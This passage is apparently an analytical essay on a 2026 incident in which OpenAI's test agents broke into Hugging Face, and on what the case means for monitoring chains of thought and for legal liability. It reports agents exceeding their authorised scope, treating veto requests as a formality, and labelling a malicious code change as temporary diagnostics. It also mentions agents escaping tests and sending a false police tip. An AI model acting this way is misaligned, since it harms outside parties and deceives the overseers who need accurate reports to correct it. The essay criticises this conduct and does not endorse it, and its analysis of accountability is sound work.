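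Agents also cleared up misunderstandings, for example by apologising to the board when their experiments set off false alarms. But their consultation was sometimes only a formality. One agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

The agents often understood messages that seemed to the investigators to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. People also rely on shared experience to understand each other, but the humans at OpenAI did not share the agents' background. The board's first message was a request for ideas about a flaw with "NO_CONSUMER", which makes sense only to someone who knows that the rest of the program never used the flawed part's output.

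People could still recognise some of what was happening. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents using an earlier message board, but decided the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not appreciate how significant these messages were, even after a second alert in early July. Hugging Face recognised the attack as a break-in and cut off access without knowing the reasons behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the attack until a week later.

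Some accounts were also misleading. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics. The description was easy to understand but suggested the wrong goal, as a robot's feint does.

### Understandable reasons that were not good ones

Once the investigators had reconstructed the agents' reasons, those reasons were as easy to follow as those of a student who can't answer an exam question, hears that everyone else is cheating and breaks into a publisher's office to look for the marking scheme. People can object to what the student is doing because they can see what it is and why the student is doing it.

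The attack fails the reasonable person standard that Rane wants to apply to AI. A reasonable person hired to test one program by one method would report that the method did not work. The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Some wrote that they had no way to alert anyone, but they did not look for one, and they could have stopped without alerting anyone.

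The agents' ethical judgements were recognisable but inconsistent. One agent found email login details on a system the group had already hacked, and asked the board whether it could write to a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first complied. The investigators think the agent that vetoed it probably took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

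The best excuse for the agents is that their training had rewarded persistence and workarounds, and that OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks. These facts make the agents' conduct less surprising but not reasonable, and they shift the question of blame to the people who trained and tested the agents.

### O'Keefe and Winter on AI that nobody can monitor

*Suspicious Minds: Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published by Lawfare, argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. It begins with the Hugging Face attack, which it calls a "conspiracy", and adds other cases from 2026 in which Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a test and hacked several companies. Its language suggests that "accountability"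 here means being held responsible.

The Hugging Face investigation provides material for an argument of this kind:

1. Blame often depends on what someone knew and intended.
2. For an AI agent, the most direct evidence of anything like knowledge or intention is often the reasoning it writes down.
3. Without that reasoning, investigators would have had commands and terse messages. They could have shown that the agents attacked Hugging Face, but would have struggled to show that many recognised it as off limits.
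4. The developer could then have described the attack as a malfunction, and outsiders would have had little evidence to test this.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already recommended chains of thought as evidence of what caused an incident.

### Who could be held responsible

The agents cannot pay damages, and punishing one copy of a model would mean little. *How to Count AIs* notes that the law would first have to establish which AI acted, which is hard when AI systems can copy themselves, merge and act in swarms. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, adds that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI did.

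OpenAI is the obvious candidate to hold responsible. It trained the models, switched off some safeguards for the test, and restarted testing on 7 July after agents had compromised one of its systems. ExploitGym's creators, the maker of the flawed software that the agents exploited, and the people who had left their login details exposed online all contributed, but none chose to run the agents. Whether current law would hold OpenAI liable is less clear. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds gaps in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers.

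The strongest objection to O'Keefe and Winter is that a company can be held responsible without anyone reading its agents' reasons. The keeper of an escaped tiger may have to pay for the damage whatever the tiger was trying to do. Investigators did not need chains of thought to connect the attack to OpenAI. According to OpenAI, both companies had found the same stolen login details, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Under strict liability, proving this connection and the harm would be enough. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. A company facing strict liability would also have its own reasons to keep its agents easy to monitor.

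The objection is convincing about compensation, but less so about prevention. A company pays only if someone notices the harm and traces it, and a victim might not notice that agents had copied its data. Money also can't repair some harms, and paying for harm doesn't show the developer what to fix. Monitoring can help with these problems. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

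A court deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would need more than the agents' reasoning. It would also need to know why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why OpenAI restarted testing ten days later. OpenAI's report describes these decisions but explains very little of the thinking behind them. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* criticises the report for including essentially no reasoning from employees and almost none in the models' own words. The law may not fill this gap. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.
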